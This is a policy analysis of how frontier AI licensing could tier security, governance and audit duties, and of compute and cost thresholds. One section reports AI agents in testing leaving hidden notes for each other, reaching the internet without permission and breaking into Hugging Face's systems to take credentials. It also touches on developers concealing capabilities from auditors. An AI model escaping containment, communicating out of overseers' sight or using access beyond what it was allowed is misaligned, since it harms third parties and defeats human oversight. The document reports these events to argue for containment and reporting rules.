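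Other studies have found heavier burdens on small firms. Bradford cited an estimate that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. He warned that surveyed companies have a political reason to exaggerate their costs and that agencies may have one to understate them, but found most of the evidence pointed toward economies of scale. *Regulation and small business*, an article by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, reached a similar conclusion about rules that impose the same requirements on every firm.

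Audits are the closest parallel to an assurance duty. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial controls at US public companies. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports median audit fees for companies that filed the Act's internal-control reports in 2004. Those with a market value of up to $75 million paid 1.14% of revenue, almost nine times the 0.13% paid by those above $1 billion. In 2003, the figures were 0.64% and 0.07%.

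Exemptions from the Act only partly relieved this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that companies without an exemption had 19% higher compliance costs than exempt companies, but that the exempt companies, which were smaller, still spent more relative to their size. The GAO's sample of 96 companies does not represent all public companies.

### Companies that stay below the line

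US securities law also provides direct evidence that companies avoid thresholds. It has added several size thresholds since 1992, and the Cato Institute (2022) describes three, at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. All three use public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A company below $75 million does not have to hire an outside auditor to vouch for its internal controls.

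Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied companies near this line between 2003 and 2008, while regulators were postponing the duty for smaller firms. Some companies deliberately stayed below the line by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and reducing the number of shares held by outsiders.

A company that invests less becomes smaller or grows more slowly, while one that reduces the number of its shares held by outsiders can lower its public float without changing its business. A developer near a licensing threshold could similarly train a weaker model, or move spending and computation into categories that the law does not count.

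Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Kaplow lists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen among the studies of the distortions this causes. In an earlier version of the US cost study, Trebbi and Zhang (2023) place the French work in a mostly European literature that finds too many firms below an efficient size and too few in the middle.

Harm can also move to the exempt firms. Kaplow cites evidence from Becker and Henderson that US air-quality rules shifted production toward new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this worsened air quality. AI customers might similarly switch to a lightly regulated developer if it could offer a model with fewer restrictions.

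None of these studies involved AI developers, and most of the companies studied had far more other companies near the threshold than a frontier developer would. A handful of licensees would be easier to monitor individually, but each would have more to gain from avoiding an expensive tier, and one evasion could matter much more.

### Estimates of what frontier AI rules would cost

The hypothetical $30 million license would cost far more than the rules that have official cost estimates. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies developing powerful models or holding large computing clusters, under the since-revoked Executive Order 14110. The reports would have covered training plans, security and safety test results.

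The department estimated that at most 15 companies would do a total of 5,000 hours of work a year. Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that this comes to about 333 hours per company if all 15 report. At $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage in a California cost assessment that Rinehart discusses, each company would spend about $33,500, or 0.03% of a $100 million budget.

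Three industry groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. The head of a crypto-payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Neither the company head's figure nor the chatbots' estimates are strong evidence, and Rinehart warns that official paperwork estimates often rest on an analyst's personal judgment. But even $815,500 is less than 1% of a $100 million budget, so disputes about the paperwork estimate hardly affect the case for tiers.

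All these figures cover only reporting and leave out the cost of making model weights hard to steal, running extensive safety tests and paying independent auditors. A license could cost tens of millions of dollars only if duties like these cost that much. The Center for AI Policy included such duties in its 2025 model bill and published a separate cost estimate with it, which is a good starting point for a drafter considering that design.

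A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission to certify frontier AI companies every year, review their protection plans and sometimes delay increases in capability. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected this to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would mostly cover through fees and penalties.

Registration fees would rise in tiers with a company's California revenue. The annual charge would be up to 0.5% of that revenue or, in some cases, based on research spending. Under the revenue formula, a company with $100 million in California revenue would pay at most $500,000, and one with $10 billion at most $50 million. A law can therefore charge small licensees less while holding them to the same safety duties.

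Compliance may also become cheaper. *Automated Compliance* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that AI will take over some compliance tasks and suggests delaying certain rules until it can. Automation would help most with documentation and monitoring, and less with duties that require guarded buildings or special hardware. A delayed rule also offers no protection in the meantime.

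### The overburden objection and the entry threshold

Uniform rules are hardest to defend for a developer that barely crosses the threshold with a model weaker than those already available to everyone. It might spend 30% of its budget on safeguards while adding almost no risk. If it gives up, customers have fewer choices and the largest companies gain. Open-source projects can be even worse off because they may use a lot of computation without earning revenue to pay for compliance.

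Omaar (2024) raised the open-source concern about the Commerce Department's reporting plan in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Crenshaw and Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, warn more broadly of crushing compliance costs for small businesses. The Chamber lobbies for business, but the concern about competition has independent support. Bradford cites research finding that environmental rules discouraged the creation of small manufacturing plants, with no sign that the effect was temporary.

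Supporters of a uniform regime can reply that the entry threshold already exempts most weak models. According to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commerce Department described the 15 or fewer companies its proposed 2024 rule would cover as well resourced, and said the rule's compute threshold was above the compute of virtually every model then in use.

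The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would apply its audits and other frontier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that most organisations use AI tools, and that their risks are quite different from those of advanced model developers. A frontier license would therefore place little burden on small businesses that only buy AI.

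How well the reply works depends on the threshold. The illustrative $30 million cost would be 30% of a $100 million training budget, the spending figure in the final text of California's SB 1047. It would be 6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 3% of training spending at the $1 billion threshold in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill. A company that can spend $1 billion on training can probably absorb the cost, but one that has raised $100 million for a single attempt may not be able to.

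A high threshold leaves some problems unsolved. It exempts dangerous models that fall below it, and Omaar warned that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models. If the threshold stays fixed while computation becomes cheaper, more developers with ordinary models will cross it. Developers also still have a reason to stop just short of the threshold, because their duties increase sharply once they cross it.

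Tiers above the entry threshold can reduce that jump, but they also have drawbacks. Bradford noted that agencies have to write more detailed rules and enforce the boundary, companies have to work out which rules apply to them, and some will reorganise to avoid regulation. An AI regulator would also risk placing a dangerous model in too low a tier. When these drawbacks are large enough, his analysis supports regulating every firm the same way.

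The costs of sorting developers into tiers matter more when there are few licensees. If a law covered 15 developers and lighter duties saved four of them $5 million each a year, the total saving would be $20 million a year. An evaluation programme to sort the developers could use up much of that, before counting any extra harm from the lighter duties. If lighter duties saved 40 developers $20 million each, the $800 million saving could pay for a great deal of evaluation. A law with a low entry threshold and expensive duties therefore has a much stronger reason to add tiers than one that covers only the few largest companies. Where the threshold is high, a drafter may help the smallest licensees more by scaling fees to revenue and letting them share secure facilities than by adding tiers.

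## Which security, governance and assurance duties should vary by tier

A tiered law can apply some duties equally to every tier. For each duty, a drafter can ask whether it does more good when the model is more dangerous, and whether anyone can know how dangerous the model is by the time the duty has to begin.

Monitoring customers for attempts to build weapons suits tiers because it matters more for a more capable model, and a developer can finish its tests before it lets customers in. Protecting the weights is harder to vary by tier. The theft of a dangerous model does more harm than the theft of a weak one, but protection has to start during training. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) told the senators behind the Romney framework, nobody can know what a model will be able to do until it has been trained.

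### What each security level adds

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it, and the FRONTIER Act's duties accumulate in a similar way. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people from AI companies, government and the security industry for the report.

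| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
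| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that a company can buy or copy, and many organisations outside AI already follow much of it. SL3 affects how researchers work, because fewer of them can access the weights and those who can must use restricted software. At SL4 a developer can no longer rely on software alone for its most important protections and may have to change how its data centres are set up. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the work towards it could take years.

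The slowest parts of reaching SL5 are buildings, hardware and vetted staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, focuses on these because they "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". For example, an SL5 developer needs rooms that block electromagnetic leakage and AI chips with security features that take manufacturers years to develop. The task force wants AI companies to prepare early enough to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

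These lead times are expert judgements, not records of completed projects. Their sources also overlap, since the task force builds on RAND's levels and Lisa Thiergart, the draft's first author, was a contact for MIRI's letter. Still, nobody can put up a shielded building in the weeks after a bad test result.

A law that moves a developer from SL2 to SL4 after a test may thus require security that the developer cannot put in place in time. The law could require the developer to stop using the model until the new security is ready. It could also split the duty, so that developers likely to reach the upper tier must prepare the facilities early but operate them at the higher level only once their tier changes. OpenAI's safety policy is close to the second approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares 12 company policies, quotes a clause that applies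 OpenAI's strictest safeguards even to models that the company only forecasts will reach its "Critical" capability level.

A statute can be more specific about the lower security levels than the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed on details of SL3. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also warned that its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. For the upper levels, a legislator would do better to name the attackers that a licensee must be able to stop and let the regulator update the measures.

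### Weights stolen before the first test

Suppose a developer trains a model from January to April under SL2 security, and a thief copies the weights in April. In May, tests find that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and in June the regulator moves the developer to the top tier. The developer then adopts much stronger security, but the thief still has a working copy of the model.

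Running a stolen model is cheap. Thieves need the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of output. Training GPT-4, by contrast, reportedly cost $78 million. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing the LLaMA leak and a later one at the French company Mistral.

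The law therefore has to set the security level from something known before training, such as planned compute, or presume that an untested model is dangerous. RAND mentioned the second approach as an option, in which developers could apply strict measures by default to potentially risky models that have not yet been assessed. A developer would start at the stricter level and move down if the tests went well. The developer could still lower security too far if a test missed a dangerous capability, but a delay in testing would not leave the weights exposed.

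A presumption of danger would make developers of weak models pay for strict security throughout training, even when a thief could download a better model for free. It should therefore exempt models whose planned compute puts them well behind the best open-weight models.

Companies' voluntary policies differ on when security measures begin. According to METR, Microsoft gives baseline security to any model that triggers its initial screening and adds more for models that score high or critical. The AI company Magic promised extra measures only after it saw evidence of dangerous capabilities, which leaves the model less protected until someone finds that evidence. The EU's code of practice requires adequate security throughout a model's lifecycle.

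Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with biological or chemical weapons, SL3 for one that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that fully automates that research. But it says the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together. A company that accepts slower research for the sake of security loses ground to competitors that do not. This is a good reason to put the top security duties in law.

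According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a research technique that makes training more efficient can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The paper proposes five cumulative levels for protecting such knowledge. Such a technique may not be tied to any single model, and a company may have it long before training the model that uses it. If a law protects these secrets at all, it should place the duty on the company, starting before any model receives a tier.

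### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI gives its account of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The company had deliberately reduced safeguards for cybersecurity tests meant to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need at deployment. Under a law that assigns tiers by capability, tests like these would decide a model's tier, but the harm occurred before they had produced a result to act on.

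Warning signs appeared before the tests. On May 12, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, which agents later used as a message board. On May 26, an agent accessed the internet without permission. OpenAI had rebuilt the store by July 8, but agents regained internet access that same day. On July 11, they used previously unknown flaws to take credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

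A tier that took effect at deployment would have come too late, and might never have applied to a model that OpenAI never planned to release. A tier that took effect once the tests produced a score would also have missed the break-in. The duties would have had to apply during training to cover the unauthorised internet access in May.

In 2024, MIRI asked that the Romney framework require evaluations during development as well as before deployment, because a model that acts on its own can cause harm during training or internal use. It also asked for stricter security "well in advance" of anyone measuring such a risk, and for security standards that guard against the model itself as well as human thieves.

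RAND's security levels deal with the theft of weights, so they do not fully cover the risk that a developer's own agents attack someone else, which could happen even if the weights were secure. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against spies and against misbehaving models overlap a good deal, but their draft has no measures specific to misbehaving models. A law that adopts the RAND levels would also need a containment duty, covering how developers isolate and monitor models during training and testing.

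The incident is weak evidence for extending strict duties to smaller developers. OpenAI would be in the top tier of most schemes, whether they used compute, revenue or capability. A tiered law whose top-tier duties began with training would have covered the incident just as well as a uniform law. If OpenAI's forecast is right that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities, the same danger could appear in lower tiers.

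A legal duty may not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI already ran its tests in environments meant to be isolated, and the agents got out through flaws the company did not know about. Requiring isolation alone would therefore have changed little, though it might have helped more to also require the developer to stop the tests after an escape.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and responsible officers

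The incident also supports reporting duties. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided the tests could continue.

Under a 72-hour reporting rule like New York's, the regulator could have known about the alert by June 30, 11 days before the agents took Hugging Face's credentials. This assumes the law counted the alert as an incident, which a definition limited to injuries or stolen data would not have done. Drafters should include escapes and unauthorised access during training and testing in the definition, even if no outsider has been harmed yet.

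Small developers should have the same duty to report incidents as large ones. The regulator watches a lower-tier model less closely and may have seen no audit of it, so an incident report could be the first sign that the model is in the wrong tier. RAND lists incident reporting at SL2, among ordinary good practice, and reporting costs little compared with secure buildings. The main risk is that the regulator receives too many trivial reports, which it can limit by setting a minimum severity for every licensee.

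Whistleblower protection costs a company even less, since it has to provide a channel for concerns and not punish people who use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists protected channels among the safeguards for the highest levels of assurance. The case for them is at least as good at the lowest levels, where audits are shallow and an employee may be the only person able to tell the regulator that the company is hiding something.

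A named responsible officer mainly helps information reach someone who can act on it. One OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. An officer with a legal duty to receive such findings might have connected them to the July incident, although appointing an officer does not by itself ensure that staff report what they see.

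Some governance duties, such as having a full-time safety committee or a board with independent directors, are expensive enough that they should vary by tier. A written plan for halting development costs little, so every tier should require one. Eight of the 12 company policies that METR compared already set conditions for a halt. Every licensee can write down who would stop a training run and how, even if most never have to do it.

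### How deep an audit should go

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The levels measure how much confidence an audit provides, not how dangerous the model is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. A law that uses the levels must still specify which level each licensee needs.

| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
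|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; the auditor queries one system from outside and sees a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; capabilities that need sophisticated testing to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, training logs and staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
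| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; adds checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and several of its authors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain business from mandatory audits.

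Audit depth is the easiest duty to scale because starting an audit late does much less damage than tightening security late. If a regulator moves a developer up a tier in June, an auditor can still examine decisions the company made in March, whereas new security measures cannot recover weights that have already been stolen. A deeper audit also requires no new buildings, and largely means more time, access and specialists.

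An auditor can review earlier events only if the developer kept records of them. An AAL-2 audit relies on training logs, records of compute use, and notes of release decisions. Every licensee, including those subject only to a light audit, should therefore have to keep these records from the start of training.

Assurance requirements for the top tier should not exceed what auditors can check. In January 2026 the authors judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon. A statute that required AAL-4 immediately would either ban top-tier models or push auditors to certify things they could not check.

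Scaling audits also means that a developer hiding a capability to stay in a low tier receives an AAL-1 audit, the level least able to uncover the deception. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing a few lower-tier licensees at random each year for an AAL-2 audit.

Audits limited to released products would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company because a developer with a well-controlled public product can also have a riskier internal one. A developer's tier should likewise depend on its most capable model, whether or not customers can use it.

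MIRI argued for mandatory outside audits of capabilities and security. An annual AAL-1 audit would cost a developer with a $100 million budget 0.3% to 0.6% of that budget, and an AAL-2 audit would cost 1% or more. Cost is therefore a weak argument against requiring a basic audit of every licensee. The political objection is stronger, since California and New York both dropped mandatory third-party checks from their bills.

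### What belongs in the common floor

A common floor makes mistakes in assigning tiers less dangerous. If an evaluation misses a capability, the developer must still protect its weights, keep complete records and report incidents. The floor should also include some capability testing, because if the law required testing only for upper-tier models, regulators would have no way to find models that had been placed too low.

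The hardest choice is how much security to require of every licensee. SL2 is affordable and has the most expert support, but it does not protect against insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 does, but it requires much tighter control over researchers. SL3 is a reasonable minimum if the entry threshold is high enough that all licensees are large developers near the frontier. If the threshold is low, SL2 makes more sense as the minimum, with SL3 for untested models that might be dangerous.

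| Duty | Place in the law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic weight security, about SL2 | Common floor | Theft is irreversible, and experts largely agree on the measures |
| Protection against insiders and organised crime, about SL3 | Disputed | Theft can precede testing, but the cost is hard to justify for weak models |
| Protection against states, SL4 and SL5 | Rises with tier | Very expensive; likely top-tier developers must prepare years ahead |
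| Protection of research techniques | Disputed | The secrets exist before any model does and are hard to isolate |
| Isolation and monitoring during training and tests | Common floor | Harm can occur before a test result assigns the tier |
| Incident reports | Common floor | Cheap, and can reveal a model in the wrong tier |
| Whistleblower protection | Common floor | Very cheap, and most useful where audits are shallow |
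| Responsible officer and halt plan | Common floor | Cheap, and needed before an emergency |
| Safety committee or independent directors | Rises with tier | The cost is heavy for a small company |
| Record-keeping | Common floor | Later audits depend on it |
| Basic capability tests | Common floor | Without them, nobody would notice that a tier was too low |
| Extensive capability tests | Rises with tier | Costly, and most valuable when basic tests find something worrying |
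| Outside audit at AAL-1 | Disputed | Affordable, but weak against concealment and politically contested |
| Outside audit at AAL-2 or above | Rises with tier | A regulator can order more depth later with little loss |
| Safeguards against misuse by customers | Rises with tier | Their value depends on capability, and tests can come before release |

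## Training compute and training cost as triggers, and how they lose accuracy

Some duties in the common floor start before anyone can test the model, so a licensing law needs at least one trigger that a developer can measure in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) offers three practical criteria for choosing a trigger. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

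Bommasani and colleagues call the first criterion determination time, the point at which someone can know the figure. Developers can estimate compute before training, but they get test results only after training, and evidence of a model's effects on society only after release. The second criterion, measurability, depends on how hard the quantity is to measure and whether experts agree on a method. The third, external verifiability, is whether anyone outside the company can check the figure. If each company decides alone whether a rule covers it, few may comply, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

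Training compute does fairly well on all three. Established methods exist for counting it, and a cloud provider or data centre operator can check a developer's claim against its own records. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, points out that developers would also find it hard to evade a compute threshold by using less compute, because the model would usually perform worse.

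Training compute measures an input to a model, and the amount needed for dangerous abilities differs by field. Executive Order 14110 accounted for this by setting a lower compute threshold for biological models, but a developer could avoid the lower threshold by adding enough other data that biological sequences no longer made up most of the training data.

### What counts as training compute

A statute that specifies only "10²⁶ FLOP" leaves open which calculations count. Developers start with pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. They usually then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected data, and often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successes. Developers also use existing models to write training examples, known as synthetic data. In distillation, they train a new model to imitate a stronger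 "teacher" model.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute used in the final training run. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

The wording of a compute or cost trigger matters a lot. For example, a hypothetical company might train a teacher model, use it to write training data, and then train the smaller model it plans to sell.

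| Computation | FLOP | Narrow count | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 9 × 10²⁵ | Left out | Included |
| Writing synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Left out | Included |
| Pretraining the final model | 2 × 10²⁵ | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning on the final model | 1 × 10²⁵ | Left out | Included |
| Total | | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.35 × 10²⁶ |

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the company needs a license only if all the compute is counted. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill referred to the "final training run", which would exclude at least the compute used for the teacher model and the synthetic data.

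Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting everything a developer spends in producing the final system, including on abandoned branches of training. They would exempt work that only reduces risk, such as filtering child abuse images out of the data, so that the rule does not discourage it. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to explain these and any exemptions in an itemised, auditable report.

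They would also exempt open resources that a developer gets for free, because records of how other people built an open model are often poor and anyone can use the model anyway. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months, to stop it from publishing a half-finished model just to keep it out of the count.

Under this exemption, if the teacher in the example were another company's open-weight model, the full count would drop to 4.5 × 10²⁵ and the student's developer would need no license. SB 1047 partly closed this gap by adding a second threshold for anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million.

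Existing guidance conflicts on whether a distilled model's training compute should include the training of its teacher model. According to Casper and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would let developers leave it out, while the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines count it. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that clause with California's wording.

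Even a complete count of training compute can miss the effect of improvements that take little compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that enhancements after training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. They suggest a safety buffer, a lower compute threshold for some duties. To catch models that such enhancements could bring to the level of a 10²⁶ FLOP model, the threshold would have to be between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

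### What counts as training cost

A cost trigger has the same accounting problem. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 became known for a training budget of about $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that this figure leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that the developer distilled to help produce V3.

Using training cost as a trigger adds other complications. A company that rents chips can use its invoice, but one that owns them has to decide how much of their purchase price to assign to each model. Legislators also have to decide whether salaries count. Bommasani and colleagues think that monetary cost is hard to compare between developers and that compute may still be the best input-based measure.

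Cost is easier to audit than compute in the common case where a developer pays another company for access to a model. The developer knows what it paid but may not know how much computation its queries used. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would trigger the duties.

The main definition in SB 1047's final text covered only models above both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, so a developer could escape it by staying below either threshold. For example, a developer could pay experts to write training data, which is expensive but uses almost no computation, and finish at $150 million and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An either-or rule would cover the same project. New York also had a $100 million floor at first but dropped it in the March 2026 amendments.

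### How quickly a fixed threshold falls behind

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP will take this much after t years:

compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ

The dollar cost falls faster because hardware improves too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain in computation per dollar at about 1.3 times, so the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 1.3 × g a year. The table assumes that the capability first cost $100 million.

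| g | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 months | $6.6 million |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 months | $1.6 million |
| 10 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 months | $0.6 million |
| 16 | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 months | $0.2 million |

Under a tiered law, the compute needed for a capability can therefore fall by a whole tier in a year or two. Suppose the entry threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the top tier starts at 10²⁷. The first company to reach some dangerous capability uses 10²⁷ FLOP and has to meet the strictest security duties. At g = 6, a rival can match the model 15 months later with 10²⁶ FLOP. Soon afterwards, a rival can do so with less than 10²⁶ FLOP and doesn't need a license.

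### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The value of g is very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a factor of about 6 a year. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then modelled a model's capability, C, as:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability additional compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so differences between them should come from compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e¹·⁷⁷ is about 6.

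The estimate varies widely by model family. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. All three families together give a plausible range of 1 (no improvement) to 50.

In the same data, capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held constant, better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 units a year, though the range is 0.1 to 0.5. The central estimate suggests that a developer that stayed just below a compute threshold would still advance at more than half the frontier's pace.

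Epoch AI's essay reviews several estimates of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. An older, widely used estimate is 3, but it covers only pretraining. The essay's author, who contributed to some of the studies, guesses that g is around 10 once all training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. With g in that interval, a capability that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need between 4 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later.

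Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have few models to compare over long periods. Holding g constant in the formula is also a simplification. In one experiment described in the essay, switching from an older design to a modern one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Nobody has published a comparable experiment near 10²⁶ FLOP, so the efficiency gains there could be quite different.

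The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, the paper tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach it. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave about 60. The author expected a factor of 20 the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

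A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* disputed the quality of its evidence much more than its estimated rate. The critic considered the method unreliable because results for individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to almost 30,000× per year. Developers also increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the progress. But the critic agreed that 3× per year was too low and, when asked for a forecast, expected the compute needed for one particular score to fall about thirteenfold between September 2025 and September 2026.

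These estimates partly measure different things. MIRI's is for catch-up, the fall in the compute others need to match a capability once somebody has reached it. Followers need less because they can distil the leader's model, copy published methods, or simply know that the goal is possible. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models. A fixed legal threshold has to account for catch-up, for which the estimates are highest and least reliable. A law that also counted the compute of the teacher model, from which another model is distilled, would lose accuracy more slowly, at least when developers train their own teachers.

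### Why more models cross the same line

A fixed threshold also captures more models each year. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado. None had when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how much computing power will be available for AI and how developers will divide it among models of different sizes. It forecasts, with 90% confidence, 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. The number above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. The paper warns that its median forecasts are probably too low, because its database contains only notable models.

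Many models that cross a fixed compute threshold will be far behind the leaders. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030. A 10²⁶ FLOP model would use one two-thousandth of that compute. Maldonado argues that a fixed threshold then burdens developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

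That argument needs care because a model can be far behind the leaders and still be dangerous. At g = 6, a developer using 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2025. If such a model would have been dangerous in 2025, it will still be dangerous in 2028 unless defences have improved or equally capable models are freely available by then. The overburden objection is strongest for developers who use a lot of compute inefficiently, because they cross the threshold with weak models.

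### Computation after training

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and often does better if it can spend longer on them. This inference-time computation happens each time somebody uses the model. The discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* mentions a combined index of benchmarks on which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with reasoning and 41 without it. Training compute doesn't reflect this difference, because it is the same whichever way the model is used.

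Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws depended on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. At the time, companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and turning to reasoning instead, although others disputed that pretraining had stalled. His legal point holds even if pretraining keeps improving models, because reasoning can add capability that a count of training compute does not reflect.

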